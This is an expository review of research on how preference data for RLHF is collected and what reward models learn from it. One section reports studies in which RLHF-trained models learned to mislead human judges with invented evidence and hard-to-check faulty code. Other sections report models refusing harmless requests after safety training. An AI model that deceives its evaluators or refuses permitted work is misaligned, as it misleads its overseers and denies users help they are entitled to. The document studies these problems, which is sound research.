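Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment on answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. In one task, people scored each answer from 1 to 7. In the other, they saw two answers and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers then converted each pair of scores into a choice, so that a 5 beats a 4 and two 5s make a tie. On 500 pairs, the two tasks gave the same verdict only 41% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks on a much larger set, and its verdicts agreed 42% of the time.

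The two tasks conflicted in almost 60% of the pairs, but most of the conflicts were mild. In 45% of the pairs, one task produced a tie and the other a winner. The tasks produced opposite winners in 14% of the pairs, which is still about a third of the pairs in which both tasks produced a winner.

Some of this conflict would have occurred even if the task had stayed the same. Bansal and colleagues also compared one rater's choices with the majority of three others who did the same pairwise task. Agreement was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side called a tie. The ratings and the choices agree on about 63% of pairs when scored the same way. This rough comparison suggests that changing the task altered the verdict about as often as changing the rater did.

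Scoring answers also produces more ties than choosing between them. People tied 41% of pairs when scoring and 31% when choosing. About 80% of Alpaca's answers scored above the middle of the scale, and people gave many of them a perfect 7. A rater who has given two answers a 7 can't show which is better.

Raters may also focus on different qualities in the two tasks. In one example, raters who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while raters who scored the answers separately marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. The paper's summary describes the opposite pattern, in which denser answers do better when scored separately, so the study gives little basis for predicting which task rewards density.

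To see whether the task affects a finished system, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices. Alpaca, which they did not retrain, wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. People then compared the picks with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Without a reward model, Alpaca won 33.9% of these comparisons. It won 39.2% with the reward model trained on scores and 45.1% with the one trained on choices.

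When people scored the answers instead of comparing them, training on choices no longer had an advantage. The score-trained system gained 5 points over plain Alpaca, and the choice-trained system gained 4.3. Each kind of training data therefore looked better when the evaluators used the same kind of judgment. Most developers collect comparisons and then test the model with comparisons, so they may overestimate how much it has improved.

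### Both judgments from the same people

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found far less conflict. For this dataset, Nvidia hired annotators through the contractor Scale AI, and three to five of them judged each pair of responses. Each annotator first scored both responses on five qualities, including helpfulness, on a five-point scale. The same person then chose the better response, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. Annotators could not call the two equal, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences.

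The difference in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. This is probably partly because annotators saw both responses while scoring and chose between them right after writing down the scores. The researchers also averaged several people's judgments and removed outliers, which reduces chance conflicts.

The comparisons still added information. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% showed a consistent preference for one response. A forced choice can separate answers that share a score, such as Alpaca's many 7s.

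Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of data, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark Movva and colleagues used.

| Training data | How the reward model used it | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | Predict the score | 93.0% |
| Preferences | Learn only which response won | 91.5% |
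| Preferences with strength | Give stronger preferences more weight | 92.7% |
| Scores, then preferences with strength | Both in turn | 93.7% |

The third row uses the usual reward-model loss multiplied by the strength of the preference:

−m · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), with m = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better"

This has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times. When training included preference strength, preferences did almost as well as scores, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. Explanations were the exception, since models trained to write out the annotators' reasons before naming a winner scored 88.1%, while models trained the same way to name only the winner scored 90.0%.

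Strength made even less difference for a finished assistant. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the model trained with DPO on the plain preferences scored 52.8, and the one trained with DPO weighted by strength scored 52.9. Both were below the model's score of 55.7 before DPO, though the DPO models improved on two other benchmarks. By contrast, the AI judge used by He and colleagues produced a better assistant when it scored replies one at a time than when it scored two together, so the result may depend on the judge.

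These results concern general quality, and a question format can affect a specific trait without changing overall scores. For example, when annotators must choose one of two answers, the rule for breaking ties matters. The guidelines for this dataset told annotators to prefer the shorter answer when two were otherwise equal. After DPO on the preferences, the average length of the assistant's answers to one set of test questions fell from about 1,730 characters to about 1,500. The rule may have contributed, but measuring how much would require a second dataset collected without it. When the researchers instead used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method related to PPO, with a reward model trained on both kinds of data, the average rose to 2,200 characters.

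### Five points, three or two

A scale with more points lets raters express more but requires them to draw finer distinctions. Ali and colleagues tested how much the extra detail helps, using the toxicity ratings from their comparison of participant groups. They trained models on the original five-point ratings, on a three-point version (disagree, neutral, agree) and on a two-point version without the neutral ratings. Compared with the untrained models, training on five points lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, three points by 0.225 and two points by 0.198.

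The five-point data produced a reduction 22% larger than the two-point data did. The paper gives nearly identical p-values for the gap between five and two points (0.0141) and the gap between five and three (0.0140), although the second gap is less than half as large and the researchers call it marginal. One of the p-values is probably a misprint, so the advantage of five points over three is uncertain.

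Ali and colleagues made the two-point and three-point scales by merging five-point answers, so no participant answered a shorter question. They acknowledge this limitation. A person who chose "neutral" on the five-point scale might have picked a side if the only options were "agree" and "disagree", and the two-point data doesn't capture that choice. The experiment therefore measures the effect of discarding detail after collection. It doesn't show how people would answer a shorter question, or whether the easier task would make them more consistent.

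Merging the answers probably also shrinks the training set. To form pairs for DPO, the researchers used the higher-rated response as the chosen one (for toxicity, presumably the one rated less toxic), so two responses with the same rating can't form a pair. If ratings were spread evenly over the five points, two random ratings would differ 80% of the time. After merging to three points, they would differ 64% of the time, and with two points, only 32% of random pairs would contain two usable, different ratings. The real ratings were not spread evenly, and the paper doesn't report how many pairs each version produced. But the two-point models may have learned from far fewer examples and still achieved about four-fifths of the reduction.

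### When raters disagree

About three people rated each response in this study, and their ratings differed for 85% of responses. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling these differences. Suppose three people rate the toxicity of two responses to the same prompt, from 1 (strongly disagree that it is toxic) to 5 (strongly agree). Response A gets 1, 1 and 5, and response B gets 1, 1 and 1. The only evidence that A is more toxic than B is one person's rating of 5.

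| How the ratings are combined | Ratings left for training | What the example teaches | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | B is better, from the objector's rating | 0.242 |
| Average, rounded to a whole point | 1,761 | B is better, since A scores 2 and B scores 1 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | Nothing, since both score 1 | 0.158 |
| One rater picked at random | 1,761 | B is better one time in three, otherwise nothing | 0.146 |
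| Full consensus only | About 260 | Nothing, since A is dropped | 0.039 |

The last figure in the second column is an estimate from the 85% disagreement rate. The majority vote discards the objection, while the average still reflects it slightly. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative and that removing it weakens training. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as requiring consensus.

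The amount of data explains some of these gaps. Requiring consensus leaves about one response in seven, and training on so few examples would change a model little even if they were perfect. Keeping every rating leaves three times as many examples as majority voting, so the 53% may be due as much to the amount of data as to respect for minority views.

The fairest comparison is between averaging and majority voting, since both leave one rating per response. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229 and majority voting by 0.158. That gap can't be due to the number of ratings, although averaging may have left fewer ties and therefore more training pairs. Averaging also did about as well as keeping every rating, while using less than a third as many. A developer may therefore be able to merge the ratings into one label, as long as a dissenting rating can still change that label.

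Majority voting also works poorly here because three raters choosing among five options often have no majority. The researchers broke ties at random, so the vote often amounted to picking one rater's answer, which may be why the two methods gave similar results.

Pairwise choices have only two options, so three raters always produce a majority. The vote instead exaggerates mild preferences. In the earlier example, raters chose the warmer reply 60% of the time. If a developer collects three votes on each pair and keeps only the winner, the warmer reply wins about 65% of the labels. At a penalty strength of β = 0.5, this raises the ideal model's share of warm replies from 69% to 77%, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. Keeping all three votes as separate comparisons would avoid this.

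Wang and colleagues dealt with disagreement by filtering. For each pair, they averaged the three most similar judgments on their scale from −3 to 3. They dropped 10% of pairs because even those three were too far apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. If two annotators slightly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second, the average is −0.33 and the pair is dropped, whereas a majority vote would have recorded a win for the first response. Filtering raised agreement among annotators (kappa) from 0.49 to 0.88, but much of that increase is automatic, because the filter removed the judgments that disagreed. The filter kept pairs with only a slight difference as long as the three judgments favored the same response, and such pairs make up about four in ten of the remaining pairs.

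### How long raters get

Ali and colleagues excluded anyone who finished their survey in under five minutes. The median participant took about ten minutes, including the consent form and background questions, which leaves less than two minutes for each reply and its five ratings. That may be enough to notice an insult, but checking whether a long answer is correct takes longer, and raters without that time have to judge by how the answer looks.

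Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when training rewards answers that look correct. They used PPO to train two small models, one to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and one to write programs. They asked people to judge 250 outputs from each model before and after training. The judges had three minutes per question and ten per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know which version had written an output.

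After training, people accepted more of the outputs as correct, but the outputs were hardly more often correct.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of answers and arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% |
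| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% |

When a model got a question wrong both before and after training, judges were also more likely to accept the later answer. With the reward model in the second row, the share of these wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and still passed the tests the judges thought of.

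The three-minute limit applied only to the people who judged the finished models. The judgments behind the second row came from evaluators who had no time limit and were told to do their best. Training on them still produced a model that misled its judges more often, so removing the time limit is not enough to prevent the problem. Wen and colleagues never varied the judges' time limit, so we don't know how many of the wrong answers their judges would have caught with an hour per question.

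The programming task comes closest to testing the effect of a hurried check. In a pilot study, the judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers had no large set of human verdicts on programs, so they imitated the judges by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward matched the judges' verdicts almost as well as the judges matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). A reward based on the full set of about 34 tests would have measured correctness much better but matched the judges less well (0.49). A developer who trains on quick human verdicts would probably get something close to the two-test reward. Giving raters more time helps only if they use it to check things they would otherwise skip.

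## Do the prompts and the candidate answers decide what a model can learn?

Even raters with plenty of time can judge only the prompts and answers they are shown, and the developer chooses both. The effect of the prompts is clearest in refusals, because the developer decides how much of the training data concerns dangerous requests.

### Adding safety data to Llama 2

In *Llama 2* (2023), researchers at Meta tested the effect of varying the amount of safety data. They fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model on about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. Even in the mixture with the most safety data, only about one example in ten was a safety example.

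Two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, scored the answers of all six versions. With more safety data, the average safety score rose, and the very low scores that mark the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same. The researchers reported distributions of scores rather than a rate of unsafe answers, so it is unclear how many unsafe answers the extra data prevented.

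They also counted false refusals on 210 borderline prompts, which look dangerous but are harmless, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a kind of candy. The rate rose from 15% to 27%, or from about 32 prompts to 57. On ordinary helpfulness prompts it rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. The 15% presumably belongs to the version with no safety data, so that version must have learned to refuse from something else. One possible source is the instructions for people writing the general demonstrations, which put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic answer.

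Sample answers show the effect of adding safety data. Asked for jokes for a comedy roast, the version trained without safety data wrote insults. The version trained with 25% of the safety data refused but then offered a few mild jokes, and the version with 50% only refused. Another prompt asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. No version recognized the dessert. The versions with the least safety data invented a savory dish, and the version with 50% called the question inappropriate and offensive. The safety score for answers to this harmless question rose from 0.53 with no safety data to 0.92 with all of it. The safety reward model therefore gave higher scores to some false refusals, and part of the measured safety gain may be excess caution.

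Meta changed the prompts for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes collecting borderline prompts and training on helpful answers to them, so the training data included alarming words followed by ordinary help. The researchers also found that an 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than a 70-billion-parameter one to be about as safe. A mixture of training data that works for one model may therefore make another too cautious or too lax.

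### The share of refusals and what they contain

In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) did the reverse of Meta's experiment, keeping the safety data fixed and varying the general data. They trained each version of their 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model on the same 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helping with harmless requests. General data made up between 10% and 60% of the training data, or from about 200 examples to about 2,700. The false refusal rate fell from 32.4% with 10% general data to 5.9% with 50%.

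The rate then rose to 11.8% at a 60% share, but that was only two more refusals on a test of 34 harmless prompts. The test of harmful requests had 16 prompts, and the researchers trained one model per mixture. They treat the best range, 40% to 50%, as exploratory. The earlier fall from 11 false refusals to two is harder to attribute to chance.

The researchers ran this scan after letting the share of general data fall too low while developing the model. They had greatly increased the number of refusal examples but kept the general data at 200 examples, so its share dropped from about 49% to 10.6%, and the false refusal rate nearly doubled, to 50%. Restoring the share brought the rate down to 23.5%, but the model still refused some requests, such as questions about how to help a friend in crisis. When the researchers added more examples of that kind, the rate halved again, though the share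 of general data barely changed. Examples close to the model's mistakes seem to help more than general ones.

Safety data raises false refusals in other settings too. In *DataRx* (2026), researchers mixed safety examples into the math data used to fine-tune three models, and safer models generally refused more harmless requests. With one source of safety data, a few examples greatly reduced harmful answers, but adding more sometimes increased them again. The researchers suggest that the examples covered too few kinds of risk and that the models overfitted to them.

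The text of the refusals also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety responses that contained a refusal statement, an explanation of what was wrong with the request, or both. The table gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that each model answered, averaged over two tests.

| Safety examples | Refusal statement only | Explanation only | Both |
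|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 46% | 65% | 40% |
| 512 | 32% | 71% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 25% | 67% | 36% |

None of these models answered more than 6% of harmful requests. With refusal statements alone, each doubling of the data made the model less willing to help, and at 2,048 examples it answered 18% of the harmless requests. Explanations alone produced no such trend. A standard refusal fits any prompt, so a model may learn to give it whenever a prompt contains alarming words, whereas an explanation has to address the particular request.

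### Two goals in one reward model

Mixing prompts can also mix the standards raters use. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 of their comparisons each, varying the split between helpfulness and harmlessness in steps of 10%. A reward model trained on only one kind did significantly worse than chance on the other, because an answer that does what the user asks usually wins a helpfulness comparison but often loses a harmlessness one.

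Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data caused fewer problems for larger reward models. When the researchers gave errors on harmlessness ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suspect that the larger models first recognize the kind of conversation and then apply the matching standard. Adding comparisons of summaries to the data did not worsen large reward models, so combining tasks is a problem mainly when their goals conflict.

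Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing standard "hidden context", which they define as any information that affects raters' choices but that the reward model does not receive. It may be a rater's goal, income, or interpretation of a vague instruction. The reward model has to give each answer a single score regardless of the hidden context.

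Suppose a user asks how to replace a wall socket, and raters compare three answers: plain instructions, instructions with safety warnings, and a refusal that recommends an electrician. Sixty percent of raters want usefulness and rank the answers in that order. The other 40% want care and rank the warnings first, the refusal second and the plain instructions last. No rater states their goal. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.30 for the warnings, 0 for the plain instructions and −1.24 for the refusal.

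| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions or warnings | 60% | 42% |
| Warnings or refusal | 100% | 82% |
| Plain instructions or refusal | 60% | 78% |

The reward model ranks the warnings first, the plain instructions second and the refusal last, which matches neither group's order. It also predicts that most raters prefer the warnings to the plain instructions, when most prefer the reverse. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this kind of training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the average share of votes it wins against the others. The warnings win 40% of votes against the plain instructions and 100% against the refusal, for an average of 70%, while the plain instructions average 60%.

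The result depends on which candidates the developer included. Without the refusal, raters compare only the two sets of instructions and prefer the plain ones 60 to 40. At a penalty strength β of 0.1, an ideal model that starts out equally likely to write either set would add warnings about 95% of the time if the candidates had included refusals, and about 2% of the time if they had not. The raters and their opinions are the same in both cases. The calculation assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score, so a real difference would be smaller.

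Raters who understood the rule could also exploit it. If those who want useful answers falsely ranked the answer with warnings below the refusal, the plain instructions would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is known to reward such misreporting.

Comparisons also don't show how much a preference matters to the person who holds it. In the researchers' example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users have high incomes. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. For the low-income minority, the same information may decide whether they can afford college. The majority wins most comparisons, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit to users from comparisons alone. Numerical scores can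 preserve that average if raters use the scale the same way, which is a reason to collect scores as well as comparisons.

The same thing happens with real labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's data and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness comparisons and 25.1% for the model trained on both. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness model was no better than chance, while the combined model was right 68.2% of the time. A large reward model can often infer from the prompt which standard applies, but trick prompts disguise harmful requests as ordinary ones, which may be why the combined model failed on some of them.

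The researchers' remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide where raters' goals conflict. The text of an answer explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% for the two together. A developer can therefore treat a low figure as a sign of mixed goals that nobody recorded. Judging each answer by the low end of its range cut the rate at which one version preferred harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, without changing its accuracy on helpfulness. The researchers did not train an assistant with these scores.

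Sometimes a developer can record the context, such as who the rater is. Community Alignment stores an ID for each rater, and Movva and colleagues used these IDs to study the dataset's strong overall preference for lists. They estimated that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs. A reward model trained without the IDs would favor lists for everyone, but one that takes the ID as input could favor paragraphs for those raters.

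### One instruction, two kinds of answers

PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction to start conversations about values, but they generated the candidate answers differently. PRISM drew each answer independently from a pool of 21 language models, at a setting that makes word choice fairly random. Community Alignment prompted a single model to write several answers at once that represent "diverse values".

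Movva and colleagues compared how paired answers differ in PRISM and Community Alignment, without using the labels. PRISM's answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For example, on abortion or religion, one answer gives concrete information and the other declines to answer. Community Alignment's answers are fairly consistent in style but differ in content, such as whether they suggest luxury or budget travel, offer practical steps or advice on mindset, or take an optimistic or critical view. PRISM's raters could therefore show that they dislike a model that won't give opinions on controversial subjects (−14 points), and Community Alignment's raters could show that they prefer practical steps to mindset advice (+17 points).

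The researchers think the sampling method probably explains the contrast. But the datasets also differ in their raters, prompts and languages, so the comparison is closer to a natural experiment than to an ablation. A stronger test would keep the prompts and the rule for choosing a winner fixed and change only the candidate answers.

### When all the candidates lean the same way

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced Community Alignment. They first measured how much variety people want. About 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India each chose among four answers to everyday chatbot questions. The researchers had selected three of the answers to differ on two scales from research on world values. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational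 ones, and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression.

People's preferences varied widely within every country. When all 21 language models answered the same questions in English, their answers were almost entirely secular and self-expressive, and their scores matched only 41% of people's. The true match may be higher, because the main analysis leaves out all cases where people chose the fourth answer, an ordinary one from Llama 3.3. The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved toward traditional values in Hindi.

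Raters usually see at most four answers, so the researchers checked how often a set of four contained the less common values. When a model wrote the four answers independently, 15% of sets had at least one traditional answer and 30% had at least one that reflected survival values. When one model wrote all four together and was told to represent diverse values, without either scale being named, the shares rose to 60% and 53%. More randomness in word choice didn't reliably help, since a model can phrase the same secular advice in many ways.

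Zhang and colleagues then took PRISM's prompts and prepared three sets of candidates: answers sampled independently from Llama 3.3, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers that Llama 3.3 generated together so that they would be diverse. GPT-4o labeled every set by choosing the answer closer to a target value, such as traditional values. The researchers trained two Llama models on each set by supervised fine-tuning, by DPO and by a form of reinforcement learning, and measured how often each trained model's answers fit the target better than the original model's.

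Models trained on either set of independently sampled answers won about half of these comparisons, the rate expected by chance. Models trained on the diverse answers won about 70% to 90%. Sampling from 21 models instead of one barely helped, because the models favor similar values. The diverse answers also improved training toward secular and self-expressive values, which the models already favored, probably because a clear contrast between answers makes any preference easier to learn.

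GPT-4o chose the winners and judged the trained models, so its mistakes could affect both steps. On pairs labeled by hand, it was right 85.8% of the time on the traditional scale and 78.3% on the survival scale. But it made the same kinds of judgments for all three sets, so its errors can't easily explain why only one set worked. The experiment shows that a model can learn a value from varied candidates, but not that people would prefer the result, and the researchers don't recommend training a product toward any one of these values. Asking a model for diverse answers also gets only the variety it can generate, and nearly half the candidate sets still had no answer reflecting survival values.

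### Comparing good answers with good answers

Candidates can also be too weak to show raters' finer preferences. If one answer is clearly bad, the label shows only that raters dislike bad answers. Bai and colleagues tested this with two sets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One set used answers mostly from early assistants. The other was split evenly among answers from those assistants, answers chosen as the best of several drafts, and answers from models already trained with RLHF. They trained an assistant for helpfulness on each set with identical settings, and raters clearly preferred the one trained on the mixed set.

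The better answers were harder to tell apart. A reward model picked the raters' choice for 74% of the pairs of early answers and 67% of the pairs from RLHF models. Those harder pairs cover the kind of text a model produces late in training. But preference training makes a model's answers less varied, so collecting new candidates from the latest model alone would make the dataset less varied each time. Anthropic partly avoided this by collecting answers from several versions of the model at once.

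### What no label can teach

The Bradley–Terry formula shows why identical candidates teach nothing. Suppose a reward model's score for an answer y includes the term w · f(y), where f(y) measures how traditional the answer is and w is the weight the model learns for that quality. Training uses only the difference between two scores, so the term contributes

w · (f(A) − f(B))

If both answers are equally traditional, this is zero whatever w is, so the label fits a reward model that rewards tradition exactly as well as one that penalizes it. Hiring more raters, choosing them more carefully or giving them better guidelines doesn't help, because none of them changes f(A) or f(B). The value gap, which is the difference in stance between chosen and rejected answers, is also zero.

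The reward model still gets a value of w, but from pretraining or from other features, such as length, that correlate with tradition in the data. Varying a quality is therefore not enough if another quality always varies with it.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limit, because it trains the model to imitate the whole answer, including what both candidates share. A developer who wants a quality that the current model never shows can write examples of it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, though, the examples were the winners among independently sampled answers. They resembled what the model already wrote, and imitating them hardly changed the model.

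## Do raters' tastes make models sound too sure?

Candidate answers often differ in how sure they sound. One may state a fact flatly while another begins with "I think", so raters can show which they prefer. A common explanation for overconfident chatbots is that raters prefer assertive answers, reward models learn this preference, and preference optimization then makes assistants more assertive than their accuracy warrants. The evidence for these three steps comes from different experiments and is stronger for some steps than for others.

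### Confident answers hide mistakes

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some outputs, they told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". For others, they asked for complex or simple language. Raters did not see these instructions. Crowdworkers supplied about 7,200 annotations of 1,500 outputs. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors such as false statements, and a third rated how assertive and complex each output sounded.

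The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was largest for assertive answers and smallest for cautious ones. They also missed more of the cases in which an assertive answer misrepresented material from the request. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing, which might have influenced their annotations, but the crowdworkers' judgments of factual accuracy still depended partly on tone.

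Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that the correlation doesn't show whether assertive answers seem better or good answers seem more assertive. An earlier experiment, on 900 outputs, helps explain how tone could affect quality scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an output's score more than any other error, and a factual mistake lowered it much less. Facts take effort to check, and raters seemed to judge them partly by their overall impression of the output. When the researchers showed an output next to the wrong request, raters marked it as less factual, even though the text was the same.

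### Hedges in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined training labels rather than overall quality scores. In four public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, they counted expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", and hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe".

| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
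| Expressions of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Hedges and expressions of certainty were both slightly more common in rejected texts. In head-to-head comparisons, raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text that expressed certainty. But they chose plain text 9% more often than text that expressed certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but don't prefer certainty itself.

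These gaps are small. About one rejected text in 20 contained a hedge, against one chosen text in 22. A fixed taste for each style also can't explain all three head-to-head figures, because two styles that lose to plain text by the same margin should tie with each other. The figures probably mix different kinds of question, and the researchers did not separate the effect of a hedge from other differences between the texts.

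Movva and colleagues, who control for length, found a larger effect in HH-RLHF. Answers that express uncertainty or deflect instead of answering directly lose 14 points in win rate, and this feature appears in 23% of the pairs. By the arithmetic used earlier, such answers win about 43% of the time. An ideal model that starts out uncertain in half its replies would remain uncertain in 43% of them at a penalty strength β of 1, but in only 6% at β = 0.1. Movva and colleagues warn that a model may learn to avoid uncertainty altogether, when raters wanted a helpful answer where one was possible.

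Not all raters prefer answers that sound sure. On Reddit, definitive and unqualified answers gain 8 points, but in PRISM, answers that assert definitive opinions lose 8. In Community Alignment, saying that the answer depends on a person's circumstances makes no significant difference. Guidelines can also make models sound less sure, as OpenAI's instruction to reward epistemic humility may have done with InstructGPT.

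### Reward models and hedged answers

Zhou and colleagues examined what a reward model learns from such labels by testing one that OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, had trained on the four datasets. They gave it 183 questions and answers about capital cities, varying the phrase that introduced the answer. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording corresponds to raters choosing the plain version more than 99% of the time. The labels were far less consistent, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the test changed only the wording, while hedged answers in the labeled data also differed from the others in many other ways.

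*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that newer reward models also penalize hedging. It tested five of them on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, with each answer written both plainly ("The answer is…") and after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model that can do the task should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one.

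All five reward models departed from this order. Their accuracy at scoring the correct answer above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 points when the correct answer was hedged. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one 46.3% of the time on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. Between a hedged and a plain version of the same wrong answer, it scored the hedged one higher 2.4% of the time.

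| Reward model | Points of accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Points lost after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The first row is the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested. It lost the least accuracy, but it was also the weakest of the five and had less to lose.

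The last column shows the effect of a correction that needs no retraining. Before a reward model computes its score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, as a direction p that stands for hedging. They then removed that component from every text:

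h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

Hedges still affected scores after the correction, but the effect now depended on whether the reward model could answer the question. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a correct answer higher without a hedge than with one 65.4% of the time when it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and 33.7% of the time when it had not. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

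The researchers believe the penalty is mostly a response to a surface feature, because such a simple correction worked. They did not trace the penalty to particular labels, so its source remains unclear. They also did not train an assistant on the corrected scores, and they note that the starting model and the training algorithm may matter too.

### Before and after preference training

Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family and told them to signal how certain they were. One model had only its first round of training, one had supervised fine-tuning, and one had RLHF. The first two used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the RLHF model used more expressions of certainty than hedges. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same difference between their base and chat versions. The chat versions had gone through both supervised fine-tuning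 and RLHF, so the Llama comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The OpenAI comparison can, but it is a natural experiment, and other things may have changed between those models.

Across nine models and about 125,000 answers, only 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct. The wording was still somewhat informative, since hedged answers were correct even less often, at 32%, compared with 25% for guessing.

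In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared open models before and after preference training, which is closer to a controlled ablation. Each model answered a question and then stated its confidence from 0 to 10. Two models trained only by supervised fine-tuning gave scores across the scale, but after one was trained with PPO and the other with DPO, their scores clustered at the top. The researchers also added random confidence scores to the answers in RewardBench. When two copies of an answer differed only in stated confidence, reward models scored the more confident copy higher, whether or not the answer was good.

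Preference training made the models more accurate as well as more confident, so their added confidence was not necessarily overconfidence. Leng and colleagues measured the mismatch with expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The paper's summary of its main experiment says that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but the results in its table are less clear. For Llama3-8B, calibration error fell in 9 of 12 tests. For Mistral-7B, it rose slightly in 5 of the 6 tests without step-by-step reasoning. A model whose accuracy rises from 72% to 76% should be somewhat more confident, and Llama's accuracy gains justified at least part of its added confidence.

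*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) measured models' confidence in two ways. The first was the probability a model assigns to its answer. By this measure, the chat version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters was less well calibrated than the base version, as OpenAI had already found for GPT-4. The second was the confidence a model states in words or numbers when asked. For several commercial RLHF models, this stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities. A model's probabilities and its wording can therefore change by different amounts.

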